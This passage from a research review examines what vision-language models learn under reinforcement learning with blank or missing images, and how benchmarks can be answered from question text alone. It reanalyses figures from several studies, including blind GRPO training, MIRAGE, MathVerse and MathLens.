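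If the wording alone shows which response is better, the model can learn the preference without using the image. Wang and colleagues call this unconditional preference. To counter it, they added pairs with the same question and response but two different images, the original and a cropped copy, so that the preference depended only on the image. This change, together with a second one that keeps the preferred response likely, raised the score from 2.28 to 2.96. The comparison without images is limited, though, because ordinary DPO had only raised the score from 2.11 before training to 2.28, which left very little gain to lose by removing the images.

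RLVR might seem less exposed to this problem, because a program checks each answer against a fact about the diagram.

### Geometry without the diagrams

Gengwei Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on Geometry3K in four ways: normally, with blank images, with random images and with the text removed. The scores below are averages over MathVision, MathVerse, MathVista and We-Math (another visual mathematics test), all with intact questions. Gains are in percentage points, and shares are recovery shares.

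| Training | 3B score | Gain | Share | 7B score | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.72 | | | 50.89 | | |
| Normal | 44.74 | 5.02 | 1 | 53.52 | 2.63 | 1 |
| Blank images | 42.25 | 2.53 | 0.50 | 53.15 | 2.26 | 0.86 |
| Random images | 42.45 | 2.73 | 0.54 | 54.23 | 3.34 | 1.27 |
| Text removed | 42.34 | 2.62 | 0.52 | 53.51 | 2.62 | 1.00 |

Training with blank images gave the 3-billion-parameter model half of the normal gain and the 7-billion-parameter model most of it. With random images, the larger model scored 0.71 points higher than it did with normal training.

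The 7-billion model's shares are sensitive to small changes in score because the gains behind them are small. If the blank-trained model had scored one point lower, its share would have been 0.48 instead of 0.86. The study gives one score per condition, so a lead of 0.71 points is weak evidence that training with wrong diagrams works better than training with right ones. The averages also combine benchmarks with very different results. In the 3-billion model, blank-image training recovered 71% of the normal gain on MathVista and 61% on MathVision, but 37% on We-Math and only 10% on MathVerse.

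The result for text removal is harder to interpret. Training on diagrams without text should have given the model more legitimate practice than training on text without diagrams, but the model did no better. Gengwei Zhang and colleagues conclude that this kind of training may make poor use of visual information. But the missing questions may also have limited the model's progress, even if it read the diagrams well.

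### Repeating the experiment

Ye and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model three times under each of four conditions. Each run lasted 100 steps and used 1,288 Geometry3K questions. They froze the vision encoder and rewarded only correct answers. The table gives the average accuracy on the 601 test questions, all with real images.

| Input during training | Accuracy | Gain in points | Recovery share |
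|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17.5% | | |
| Real image | 41.3% | 23.8 | 1 |
| Caption | 34.6% | 17.1 | 0.72 |
| No image | 31.2% | 13.7 | 0.57 |
| Gray canvas | 30.0% | 12.5 | 0.52 |

The share for gray canvases varied little between the three runs, from 0.48 to 0.55. Captions helped more than gray canvases, so the model can learn some of what a diagram teaches from text instead. An untrained copy of the same small model wrote the captions without seeing the questions, and the details it left out may explain part of the remaining gap between captions and real images.

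The 7-billion-parameter experiment had one run per condition. The untrained model answered 141 of the 601 questions correctly, the model trained on real images 290, and the model trained on gray canvases 257. The recovery share is 116/149, or 0.78, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 0.92. Training with the diagrams therefore added 33 correct answers, or 5.5 percentage points, compared with 11.3 points in the smaller model.

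The two studies found similar shares for blank or gray images, 0.50 and 0.52 in the smaller model and 0.86 and 0.78 in the larger one. Ye and colleagues tested on new questions from the same collection and found gains of 12 to 25 points, while the other study tested on four outside benchmarks and found gains of two to five points.

### Other training questions

Gengwei Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same four benchmarks with MMR1-V0, a mixed collection of 7,000 visual mathematics problems, and again with CLEVR, a set of questions about simple rendered shapes.

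| Training set | Model | Normal gain | Blank-image gain | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMR1-V0 | 3B | 8.51 | 7.06 | 0.83 |
| MMR1-V0 | 7B | 4.42 | 3.90 | 0.88 |
| CLEVR | 3B | 3.52 | 2.52 | 0.72 |
| CLEVR | 7B | 1.04 | 1.48 | 1.42 |

The choice of questions mattered more than the presence of images. Both models improved more when trained on MMR1-V0 with blank images than when trained on Geometry3K with its diagrams.

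Training on CLEVR with blank images gave the strangest result. A typical CLEVR question asks how many objects of some colour and shape are in the scene, so with a blank image there is nothing to count and hardly any mathematics to practise. Yet the 3-billion-parameter model gained 2.52 points on mathematics benchmarks, almost the same as the 2.53 it gained from Geometry3K with blank images. Some of the gain from blank geometry problems may therefore have little to do with geometry.

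Ye and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter model on 23,542 questions from ViRL39K, with two runs per condition. They tested each model on held-out questions with the same kind of input it had trained on. Accuracy rose by 20.4 points with real images and by 14.9 points with gray canvases. The 14.9-point gain means that the model got much better at answering ViRL39K questions without an image. Because the two models were tested on different inputs, dividing 14.9 by 20.4 would not give a recovery share.

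In a third study, *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B on about 8,000 physics questions that GPT-5-mini had judged to need their images. They trained one version normally and another "blind", with black images in place of the real ones. Their benchmark presents every problem at four levels, from entirely in text to entirely inside an image. On the text version, accuracy rose from 9.9% to 18.3% after normal training and to 20.9% after blind training. On the image version, it rose from 6.4% to 10.8% and 13.0% respectively. But on two outside physics benchmarks, PhyX and OlympiadBench, normal training was clearly better for this model.

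Xiang and colleagues stress that the gap between scores on the text and image versions widened from 3.5 points to 7.5 after normal training and 7.9 after blind training. Better use of images should have narrowed it. But part of the widening occurred because all the scores roughly doubled. The image score was 65% of the text score before training, 59% after normal training and 62% after blind training, so in relative terms the gap widened only slightly.

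### Do larger models gain more from blind training?

Gengwei Zhang and colleagues say models do get better at visual questions by training without the images. On Geometry3K questions with blank images, accuracy rose 2.8 points in the 3-billion-parameter model, from 7.6% to 10.4%, and 4.4 points in the 7-billion-parameter model, from 9.7% to 14.1%.

Contrary to the claim, blank-image training raised the benchmark average with real images more in the smaller model than in the larger one. The smaller model gained 2.53 points and the larger one 2.26 after Geometry3K, 7.06 and 3.90 after MMR1-V0, and 2.52 and 1.48 after CLEVR. Only random images helped the larger model more. On geometry problems, blank-image training recovered a larger share of the larger model's gain from normal training because that gain was only about half the smaller model's, 2.63 points against 5.02. The larger model started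 11 points higher, which may have left it less to gain from any training.

The results of Ye and colleagues support the claim on Geometry3K's own test questions. When tested with real images, models trained on gray canvases gained 12.5 points at 3 billion parameters and 19.3 at 7 billion, while the gain from training on real images was nearly the same at both sizes. In this case, the recovery share rose because blind training worked better for the larger model.

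Gengwei Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models produce more correct answers without the image and so have more to learn from. Their starting rates, 9.7% for the larger model and 7.6% for the smaller, fit this explanation. In the other study, though, the larger model gained more from blind training but did not start out better. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 8.0% of gray-canvas questions correctly and the 3-billion-parameter model 9.0%.

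### How a blank image can still produce a reward

GRPO learns about correctness only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If each response is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a group of five is mixed is

$$P_{\text{mix}}(p)=1-p^5-(1-p)^5.$$

The subtracted terms are the chances that all five responses are right and that all five are wrong. For the 7-billion-parameter model's starting rate of 9.7%, the first term is negligible and the second is 0.903⁵, or about 0.60, so about 40% of groups would be mixed. For the 3-billion-parameter model's starting rate of 7.6%, 33% of groups would be mixed.

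These are upper limits because they assume that every question is equally easy to guess. Suppose the model had a 50% chance of guessing correctly on 19.4% of the questions and no chance on the rest. Its average would still be 9.7%, but only 18% of the groups would be mixed. If it always answered the same 9.7% of the questions correctly and never the others, no groups would be mixed. The curve of $P_{\text{mix}}$ against $p$ bends downwards, so any spread in difficulty lowers the average $P_{\text{mix}}$ below its value at the average $p$.

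Even if only 18% of groups were mixed, the model would have plenty to learn from. Ye and colleagues used 512 questions per step in their Geometry3K runs, so about 92 groups would be mixed at every step. At a success rate of 9.7%, about four fifths of mixed groups contain exactly one correct response, which receives the large advantage of +2. But on their constructed scenes, only 2 to 5% of the blind groups for the main question type were mixed at the start.

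A low average success rate doesn't always prevent learning. *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (2026) used GRPO to train two Qwen3-VL models on spatial reasoning problems. With plain images, training made little difference. The 4-billion-parameter model went from 1.4% to 0.8%, and the 8-billion-parameter model from 0.2% to 0.4%. With helpful text symbols drawn on the images, the smaller model also started at 1.4% but reached 5.2%. An average doesn't show how the successes are spread over the questions, or whether what the model learns from one success helps it with other questions.

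### Does the model just become a better guesser?

Very few Geometry3K problems can be solved from the text alone, yet untrained models answer 8 to 10% correctly with a blank image. Most rewarded responses must therefore contain a guess or an invented measurement.

On Geometry3K, the 3-billion-parameter models trained on gray canvases gained 12.5 points when tested with real images and 1.4 points when tested with gray ones. If they had mainly learned to guess, they would have improved most when the test images were also missing. Instead, they needed the diagrams to use what they had learned. Gengwei Zhang and colleagues likewise found that training on corrupted questions gave no clear advantage over normal training when the test questions had the same corruption.

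Guessing and other ways of answering from the text probably matter more on other data, such as ViRL39K, where the model gained 14.9 points when tested without images. Xiang and colleagues tested the role of the text by training Qwen3-VL-4B on black images and deleting some or all of the text from the training questions. They recorded the largest gain the model reached on two mathematics benchmarks with real images. With a quarter of the text deleted, it gained about 26.6 points on MathVerse and 19.0 on MMK12, a set of school problems. With all of the text deleted, it gained almost nothing on either benchmark.

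Xiang and colleagues also deleted one kind of text at a time. In mathematics, removing the answer options noticeably reduced the gains, as one would expect if the model had been exploiting them. In physics, blind training usually still worked after they removed only the numbers, only the formulas or only the options. They conclude that the model picks up many weak cues and regularities in the text. But a model also needs the text to practise legitimate reasoning, so the fact that the gain disappeared without it fits both explanations.

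Some improvement may not depend on correct rewards. As Ye and colleagues note, other researchers have found that some Qwen models improve at mathematics even under random or incorrect rewards, and all the models in these blind-training experiments are Qwen models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) examines the effect in OLMo-2, an open language model. Two checkpoints of the model trained on the same responses with the same random rewards had different outcomes, so luck in which responses were rewarded cannot explain the difference. Prompts made entirely of random tokens, with no hint of a task, produced little improvement. A useful control for blind training would therefore keep the questions and blank images but assign rewards at random. If scores still rose, the improvement would not depend on rewarding correct guesses.

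### Is it only the answer format?

A model can learn where to write its answer from blank images as easily as from real ones.

In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, the checker could extract an answer from the untrained 3-billion-parameter model on 497 of the 601 test questions. On those questions, training with real images added 20.0 points, training with gray canvases added 10.1, and training with no image added 10.7. Gray canvases and no image thus recovered 0.51 and 0.54 of the gain from real images, almost the same shares as on the whole test. The other 104 questions account for about a third of the gain from gray canvases, so learning to give answers the checker can extract may explain part of the gain from training without real images, but probably not most of it.

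Xiang and colleagues instead counted only the improvement after the format reward had passed 90%. From then on, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still gained 21.2 points on MMK12 with normal training and 19.1 with blind training. On MathVerse, it gained 9.6 points with normal training and 3.9 with blind training. The experiment with all the text deleted also suggests that the gains come from more than learning the answer format. A model could still have learned the format from those empty questions, but its accuracy hardly rose.

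Neither check rules out subtler habits, such as stopping a calculation too early but still giving a readable answer. These habits would help explain why training on blank CLEVR questions raised mathematics scores.

### Better reasoning in text

Gengwei Zhang and colleagues favour the explanation that training mainly strengthens the language model's reasoning. Without the diagram, the model may invent a length but still do sound algebra, which makes a correct answer more likely. When it is later given the diagram, it can apply the same algebra to the right lengths.

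Their results on MathVerse fit this account. Blank-image training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 3.9 points on the text-dominant version of the problems. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points on the vision-intensive version, where more of the information is only in the diagram. Normal training also helped more on the text-dominant version, raising accuracy by 5.0 points compared with 0.8 on the vision-intensive version.

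Training on text alone can also improve performance on images. Mistral trained its Magistral models with reinforcement learning on text-only data, starting from models that could already process images. *Magistral* (2025) reports that the score on MMMU, a benchmark with questions from many academic subjects, rose by 5% to 70%. On the vision version of its harder successor, MMMU-Pro, the score rose by 12% to 52.1%. The largest improvements came on scientific questions that require reasoning in text. *VOLD* (2025) combined GRPO on text problems with imitation of a text-only teacher model, which improved visual reasoning without training images. In *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), adding a round of text-only reinforcement learning after training with images helped further.

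Such text problems, though, contain everything needed to solve them, unlike a geometry problem with a blank diagram. *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model* (2025) found that even nearly perfect performance on text tasks did not automatically transfer to the same kind of task with images. Text training was still a good starting point for later training with images.

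Better reasoning also doesn't explain one result from Ye and colleagues. They tested their 3-billion-parameter models, trained on Geometry3K, on cued readout, a task that involves almost no reasoning because the plot marks the point to read. The untrained model solved 32.0% of the pairs. Training with real images added 14.3 points, and training with gray canvases added 13.8, even though the blind-trained models had seen no plots or diagrams during training. After training on ViRL39K, blind-trained models also came within four points of image-trained ones on the discovery task, where the question only describes the point. The most likely explanation is that the untrained model could already read many of these values but did not reliably report them, and practice at answering questions of any kind made it more reliable.

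### Why blank images don't ruin the model's vision

Training on thousands of blank images could have taught the model to ignore its visual input. Gengwei Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why it didn't. Most responses with invented content are wrong, so training either discourages them or has no effect on them. Reinforcement learning also changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does.

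For the second point they rely on *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which compared the two methods on language models and robotics models. At similar performance on a new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. How much a model forgot depended on how far its responses on the new task had moved from the original ones, measured by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the starting model because it reinforces responses that the model already produces. This can explain why a blind-trained model can still read diagrams, but explaining why it improves also requires one of the other explanations.

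Blind training does some damage. In the find-and-bind test by Ye and colleagues, which names a point without marking it, the share of pairs solved was 2.8 percentage points lower for the 3-billion-parameter models trained on gray canvases than for the untrained model. Each of the three runs failed on 45 to 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved, and 39 of these pairs were the same in all three. The vision encoder was frozen, so the visual tokens had not changed, and the loss must come from how the language model used them. The blank images are probably not the main cause. The three runs all gave the same wrong answer to an individual image in 39 cases, and in 29 of those, at least one model trained with real images gave that answer too.

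## How well do models answer when the image is missing at test time?

### Language priors and leaked questions

A model can often do well at visual question answering from the question alone. If "tennis" is the most common answer to questions that begin "What sport", a model can say "tennis" to all of them without using the pictures. Researchers call such expectations about answers language priors. The task goes back to *VQA*, for which Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected about 760,000 questions on 250,000 images. They expected success to require a more detailed understanding of an image than writing a generic caption does.

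*Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) addressed the problem by pairing each question with two similar images that have different answers, an early form of the counterfactual pair. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2018), Agrawal, Batra and colleagues instead rearranged the data so that the common answers differed between training and test.

Neither fix carried over to later benchmarks. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) found that many benchmark questions didn't need their images, and that some had leaked into the models' training data. The paper introduced MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions individually checked by people. The best of 16 vision-language models scored under 60 on it. *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024) lists the six benchmarks that MMStar's questions came from. One is ScienceQA, where a text-only language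 model could solve more than half of the original questions.

### Commercial models without their images

*MIRAGE* repeated the test on four commercial models: GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since succeeded all four. The researchers sent the usual prompts from six benchmarks but left out the images or video frames. The benchmarks were MMMU-Pro (academic subjects), Video-MMMU and Video-MME (videos), VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medical expertise). On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy. The share ranged from 60 to 99% across benchmarks and was highest in medicine.

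Guessing inflates these raw ratios. The VQA-RAD questions are all yes-or-no, so random guessing would score about 50%, which is at least half of any model's accuracy with the image. On MicroVQA, which has five options per question, GPT-5.1 kept 71% of its accuracy without the image, or 57% after correcting for chance.

The researchers also applied B-Clean, their filter for questions that models can answer blind, to three of the benchmarks and three of the models. The table gives accuracy in percent. The blind scores are calculated from the reported counts.

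| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | With images, after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 67.1 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 68.2 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 41.1 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 39.1 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 15.4 |
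| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 22.1 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 23.2 |

The counts for Gemini-3-Pro contradict *MIRAGE*'s claim that every model's score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points.

Cleaning removed 74 to 77% of the questions. Lucky guesses must account for much of this, since they alone would remove 49% of five-option questions. The models' results on the remaining MMMU-Pro questions are good evidence that they use images. No model had answered any of these questions correctly without the image, but with it they answered 67 to 73% correctly. On the remaining MicroVQA questions they scored 15 to 23%, about what random guessing would give.

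GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro also swapped second and third place on both MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. The researchers take this as a sign that answers from text had inflated the original rankings. But the two models are now only about five questions apart out of 428 on MMMU-Pro and ten out of 514 on MedXpertQA-MM, so the swaps could easily be chance.

### A chest X-ray model that takes no images

*MIRAGE* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays. On the held-out test questions, the model beat all the commercial models in the comparison and the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was released about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers in pre-training.

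The comparison favours the small model, which was trained on questions of exactly this kind, while the radiologists presumably had no such practice. We can infer little from it about how the commercial models reach their answers. But it shows that a model can score highly on ReXVQA using only regularities in the wording of the questions and options, so a high score can't establish that a model reads X-rays.

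### Leaving the image out, or asking for a guess

In a blind evaluation without a substitute picture, the tester can either omit the image without saying so or tell the model that the image is missing and ask for a guess. Benchmark builders often use the second method to find questions that models can answer without the image.

*MIRAGE* tested GPT-5.1 with the image silently omitted and with a prompt that asked it to guess. The guessing prompt was identical except for an added passage stating that "the image has been removed for this question" and asking for a best guess with a reason. Accuracy was lower with the guessing prompt on all three benchmarks. Across the 30 subjects of MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher with silent omission in 23, higher with guessing in five, and tied in two.

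The researchers infer that the model reasons cautiously from the text when told that the image is missing, but otherwise behaves as though there were an image and uses patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when told. If so, a benchmark filtered with the guessing prompt still contains many questions that models can answer without the image.

The practical warning holds whatever the cause, but the evidence for two ways of working is weak. It comes from one model, and the added passage also changed the task by asking for a reason and contradicting the rest of the prompt, which still included an instruction to answer from the image. A control that added an equally long but irrelevant instruction would help separate these effects.

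*Mirage Probes* (2026) labelled responses from two open models by comparing what each model wrote with and without the image, then trained probe classifiers on the models' internal activations to predict the labels. The probes succeeded, while a simple classifier that used only the words of the questions did not. The paper distinguishes between answers that come from language priors and answers for which the model builds false visual content internally, and argues that cleaning up a benchmark's text can only deal with the first kind. The labels are indirect, however, because a model that gives the same answer with and without an image may still have used the image when it had one.

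### Do models notice that the image is missing?

*MIRAGE* tested whether models say when an image is missing, using 200 open-ended questions about images that did not exist. On average, the commercial models described visual details without signs of doubt in more than 60% of cases. One gave the number on a Texas licence plate. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90 and 100% for most models.

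Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, tested 28 newer models with and without images on 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. The questions are about evidence such as spectra, gel images and microscope pictures. While building the benchmark, they removed or revised questions that could be answered without the images. Average accuracy fell from 35.5% with images to 21.0% without them, and every model did worse. Models pointed out that the image was missing and declined to answer in only 9.2% of the text-only responses.

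| Model | With images | Without images | Declined because the image was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) | 53.2% | 19.2% | 48.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 8.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |
| Intern-S1 Pro | 16.3% | 15.6% | 0.5% |

The models declined to answer in 9.2% of cases on average, but three of them account for 57% of those responses. Grok 4.7 and the two GPT-6 models declined about half the time, while the other 25 models declined in 4.4% of cases. Claude Opus 5 never declined.

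Declining to answer also distorts the accuracy figures, because Han and colleagues count it as a wrong answer. Without images, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell 33.8 points and Gemini 4 Argon's fell 23.5, but GPT-6 Astra declined 536 questions and Gemini 4 Argon declined only nine. GPT-6 Astra was right on about 38% of the 580 questions it answered, compared with 32% for Gemini 4 Argon. The 38% isn't a fair score either, because GPT-6 Astra may have answered mainly the questions whose text contained useful clues. A blind evaluation should report accuracy on all questions and on answered questions, since a low blind score can result from declining because the image is missing as well as from dependence on the image.

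The prompt asked for an answer and did not offer declining as an option, so the low rates of declining partly reflect instruction-following. For ten of the 28 models, the two conditions also differed in details such as the formatting of the options. These differences probably didn't cause the overall drop, because six models with matching records dropped even more, by 16.8 points on average.

Training can make models decline more often. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) fine-tuned ten open models to recognise blank and unrelated images. Before training, the models answered 45 to 88% of questions about such images as if the evidence were there, depending on the model. After training, they did so for 3 to 18%, and never when the image was blank. The remaining failures involved images of the right kind but the wrong subject, such as another patient's scan. The trained models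 also sometimes declined when the image was valid.

### When one image out of several is enough

A model may need only one image to answer a question about several, and removing all the images would not reveal this shortcut. *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee et al., 2026) audited 32,688 multi-image questions from 19 public benchmarks. Four open models filtered out the questions that all four could answer from a single image. Two commercial models then independently judged each remaining question, and a person settled their disagreements. A single image was enough for 21.2% of the questions, and the text alone was enough for another 3.0%.

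The 3.0% and the much larger 70 to 80% of accuracy that models kept in *MIRAGE* measure different things. The audit counted only questions whose text settles the answer, while a blind score also includes lucky guesses and correct answers that the text only makes likely. The benchmarks differ too, and the share varied widely even within the audit. In MV-MATH, a set of mathematics problems with several images, the text alone settled 16.1% of the questions.

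To check the audit, Cho and colleagues tested 23 open models with all images visible, with one visible and the rest gray, and with all gray. They calculated what share of the accuracy gained from seeing all the images remained when the models saw only one. The median share was 78% on questions the audit had rejected as answerable from one image or from the text, and 18% on questions it had kept.

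The models also seem to use the shortcut where it doesn't work. On questions that need several images, 75 to 85% of three models' wrong answers matched an answer the same model gave when it was given only one of the images. Wrong options picked at random would have matched 46 to 53% of the time.

### Does reinforcement learning make models depend less on the image?

All of these tests evaluated existing models. Measuring what reinforcement learning changes requires running the same blind evaluation before and after training. Gengwei Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-VL, using the models they had trained on Geometry3K. The scores are averages over the same four benchmarks used earlier.

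| Model | Training | Real images | Blank images | Loss in points | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 39.72 | 23.82 | 15.90 | 0.60 |
| 3B | Normal GRPO | 44.74 | 26.12 | 18.62 | 0.58 |
| 3B | GRPO with blank images | 42.25 | 25.45 | 16.80 | 0.60 |
| 7B | None | 50.89 | 29.20 | 21.69 | 0.57 |
| 7B | Normal GRPO | 53.52 | 30.68 | 22.84 | 0.57 |
| 7B | GRPO with blank images | 53.15 | 31.54 | 21.61 | 0.59 |

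Blanking the images lowered scores more after normal training than before it, by 18.62 points instead of 15.90 in the smaller model and by 22.84 instead of 21.69 in the larger one. Gengwei Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that this kind of training leads models to rely more heavily on what they expect from text. If that meant the trained models use the image less when they answer, the drop should have been smaller after training.

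The conclusion makes more sense as a claim about where the improvement comes from. Models trained on blank images still gained much of the usual benefit, and models trained normally kept part of their gain when the test images were blank. The smaller model gained 5.02 points with real test images and 2.30 with blank ones, and the larger model gained 2.63 and 1.48. So roughly half of the improvement on these benchmarks doesn't need an image at test time. This is compatible with the models using images as much as they did before training.

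The larger loss also doesn't show that the models learned to see better, because improving at algebra alone would make a model lose more accuracy when the diagram is removed. The share of accuracy kept without the image fell by less than two percentage points in the smaller model and stayed the same in the larger one. More than half of the growth in the smaller model's average loss comes from MathVista, where the loss rose from 23.30 points to 29.60. With one training run per condition, the larger model's 1.15-point increase could be noise.

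Two other experiments also showed no sign that training makes models depend less on the image. Ye and colleagues found that normal training raised scores on Geometry3K's own test questions by 23.8 points with the diagrams but only 3.6 without them. A much smaller share of the gain remained than in the other study, probably because few of these problems can be solved from the text alone.

The second experiment used several images per question. Cho and colleagues trained three models with GRPO, and the differences they report imply the following changes in accuracy on 1,000 questions.

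| Model | Change with all images | Change with all images gray |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +2.0 | −0.3 |

In the first two models, training changed both scores by almost the same amount, so the images mattered about as much as before. In Qwen3.5-9B, the images mattered slightly more after training.

### How much the text reveals

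MathVerse presents the same problems in versions that put more or less of the information in the text. Gengwei Zhang and colleagues broke down the 7-billion-parameter model's results by version. The table lists the versions in order, from the one that states everything in words to those that leave more to the diagram.

| Version | Untrained: real | Untrained: blank | Loss | After GRPO: real | After GRPO: blank | Loss |
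|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | 54.82 | 50.51 | 4.31 | 59.77 | 52.28 | 7.49 |
| Text-lite | 48.73 | 28.17 | 20.56 | 50.63 | 30.58 | 20.05 |
| Vision-intensive | 45.94 | 20.05 | 25.89 | 46.70 | 21.57 | 25.13 |
| Vision-dominant | 45.81 | 23.86 | 21.95 | 47.46 | 24.49 | 22.97 |

As expected, a blank image lowers the score least in the version whose text contains all the information. But after GRPO, the drop grew most in that version, from 4.31 points to 7.49. In the other three versions, where the model needs the diagram, the drop changed by about one point or less, and in two of them it shrank. If GRPO had taught the model to extract more from diagrams, the drop should have grown in those three versions.

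The text-dominant result also fits poorly with the opposite view, that training mainly strengthens reasoning from text. Only 1.77 of the 4.95 points gained with real diagrams remained with blank ones, even though the text was complete. A diagram may help the model organise information already in the text, or a blank image may itself hurt performance. Testing the same text with no image would help distinguish these explanations, but the published breakdown doesn't include that condition.

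### A benchmark on which the blank image did better

In one case, the real images seem to have lowered a model's score. On MathVision, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 18.19% with the real images and 18.91% with blank ones. Gengwei Zhang and colleagues suggest that the diagrams in these hard competition problems distract a small model. Blank images lowered the larger model's score by 5.27 points, and after GRPO they also lowered the smaller model's score, by 1.91 points.

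MathVision has 3,040 problems, so the difference of 0.72 points is 22 answers. Suppose half of the correct answers were the same in both conditions. The model would then have solved about 276 problems only with the real image and about 298 only with the blank one. If the image made no difference, each of these 574 problems would be equally likely to be solved with either image, and the two counts would typically differ by about 24. A gap of 22 is therefore no evidence that the real image hurts performance.

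More likely, the small model got almost nothing from the diagrams in problems it mostly couldn't solve anyway. The general claim that visual information can hinder smaller models rests on this one comparison, because the same model scored 15 to 26 points lower on each of the other three benchmarks when the images were blank.

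## Which abilities improve: perception, reasoning, or the link between them?

Four studies have tried to split a benchmark gain into its parts, and their results differ most on perception. One finds that perception improves after reinforcement learning, another finds no significant change, and in the other two the result depends on the training recipe or the size of the model. Small samples explain part of the disagreement, and different definitions of perception explain much of the rest.

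### Three scores for three recipes

Li and colleagues compared OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and ReVisual-R1, three model families that start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and have released checkpoints from every training stage. They scored each checkpoint on vision, alignment and reasoning. Vision meant answering correctly with the image but not with a black one, alignment meant answering correctly from both the image and a description of it, and reasoning meant solving text-only mathematics problems.

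| Recipe | Score | Original model | After cold start | After RL | Change from RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | Vision | 38 | 47 | 42 | −5 |
| | Alignment | 46 | 55 | 61 | +6 |
| | Reasoning | 63 | 78 | 78 | 0 |
| MMR1 | Vision | 38 | 44 | 50 | +6 |
| | Alignment | 46 | 46 | 54 | +8 |
| | Reasoning | 63 | 60 | 62 | +2 |
| ReVisual-R1 | Vision | 38 | 40 | 35 | −5 |
| | Alignment | 46 | 56 | 59 | +3 |
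| | Reasoning | 63 | 81 | 88 | +7 |

Only the alignment score rose in all three recipes during reinforcement learning. The vision score fell in two and rose in one. Average accuracy on four visual reasoning benchmarks rose at every stage of every recipe, so it did not reveal the declines. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would also have missed OpenMMReasoner's five-point drop in vision during reinforcement learning, because a nine-point gain during the cold start left its final score four points above the original model's.

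The paper gives no sample sizes or error bars. Every score is a whole number, which would fit about 100 questions per test. If 20 of 100 questions randomly switched between right and wrong, the score would typically move by about 4.5 points, so the changes in vision are no larger than chance could produce. The evidence for alignment is better, because its scores rose by a total of 17 points over the three recipes, while chance would typically move that total by about eight. But if each score were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance that at least one of the three scores would rise in all three recipes is 1 − (7/8)³, or 33%.

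The scores also seem to depend on how the researchers ran the test. In another of the same paper's experiments, OpenMMReasoner's cold-start model scored 34 on vision, 21 on alignment and 26 on reasoning, far below the 47, 55 and 78 above. Reinforcement learning again raised alignment, by eight points, but it raised reasoning by eight points too.

An alignment score can rise without a better link between vision and reasoning, because a model that makes fewer algebra mistakes will solve more problems from both the image and the description. The results of the first two recipes count against this explanation, since their alignment rose by six and eight points while text-only reasoning barely moved. But the reasoning test uses competition problems and the alignment test uses MathVista's mathematical questions, so a model could improve at the mathematics in MathVista without improving at competition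 problems.

### Asking about single facts in a diagram

A more direct way to test perception is to ask the model what the diagram shows. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (Chung, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathLens, a benchmark of 926 geometry problems. Each problem starts as a list of formal facts, such as "angle DFB is 65°". A program uses this list to draw a new diagram, write a complete text description and generate about seven two-option questions, called perception probes. One probe might ask which of two angles measures 65°.

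The researchers use these versions to sort a model's failures. If the model fails a probe but solves the problem from text, they count a perception error. If it passes the probes but fails on the text, they count a reasoning error. If it passes both but still fails with the diagram, they call the error "multimodal-specific".

They tested released models before and after reinforcement learning. Six of these models descend from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 38.9% with text and 33.2% with diagrams. The table shows accuracy just before and after the reinforcement learning stage.

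| Model | Cold start | Text version | Diagram version |
|---|---|---|---|
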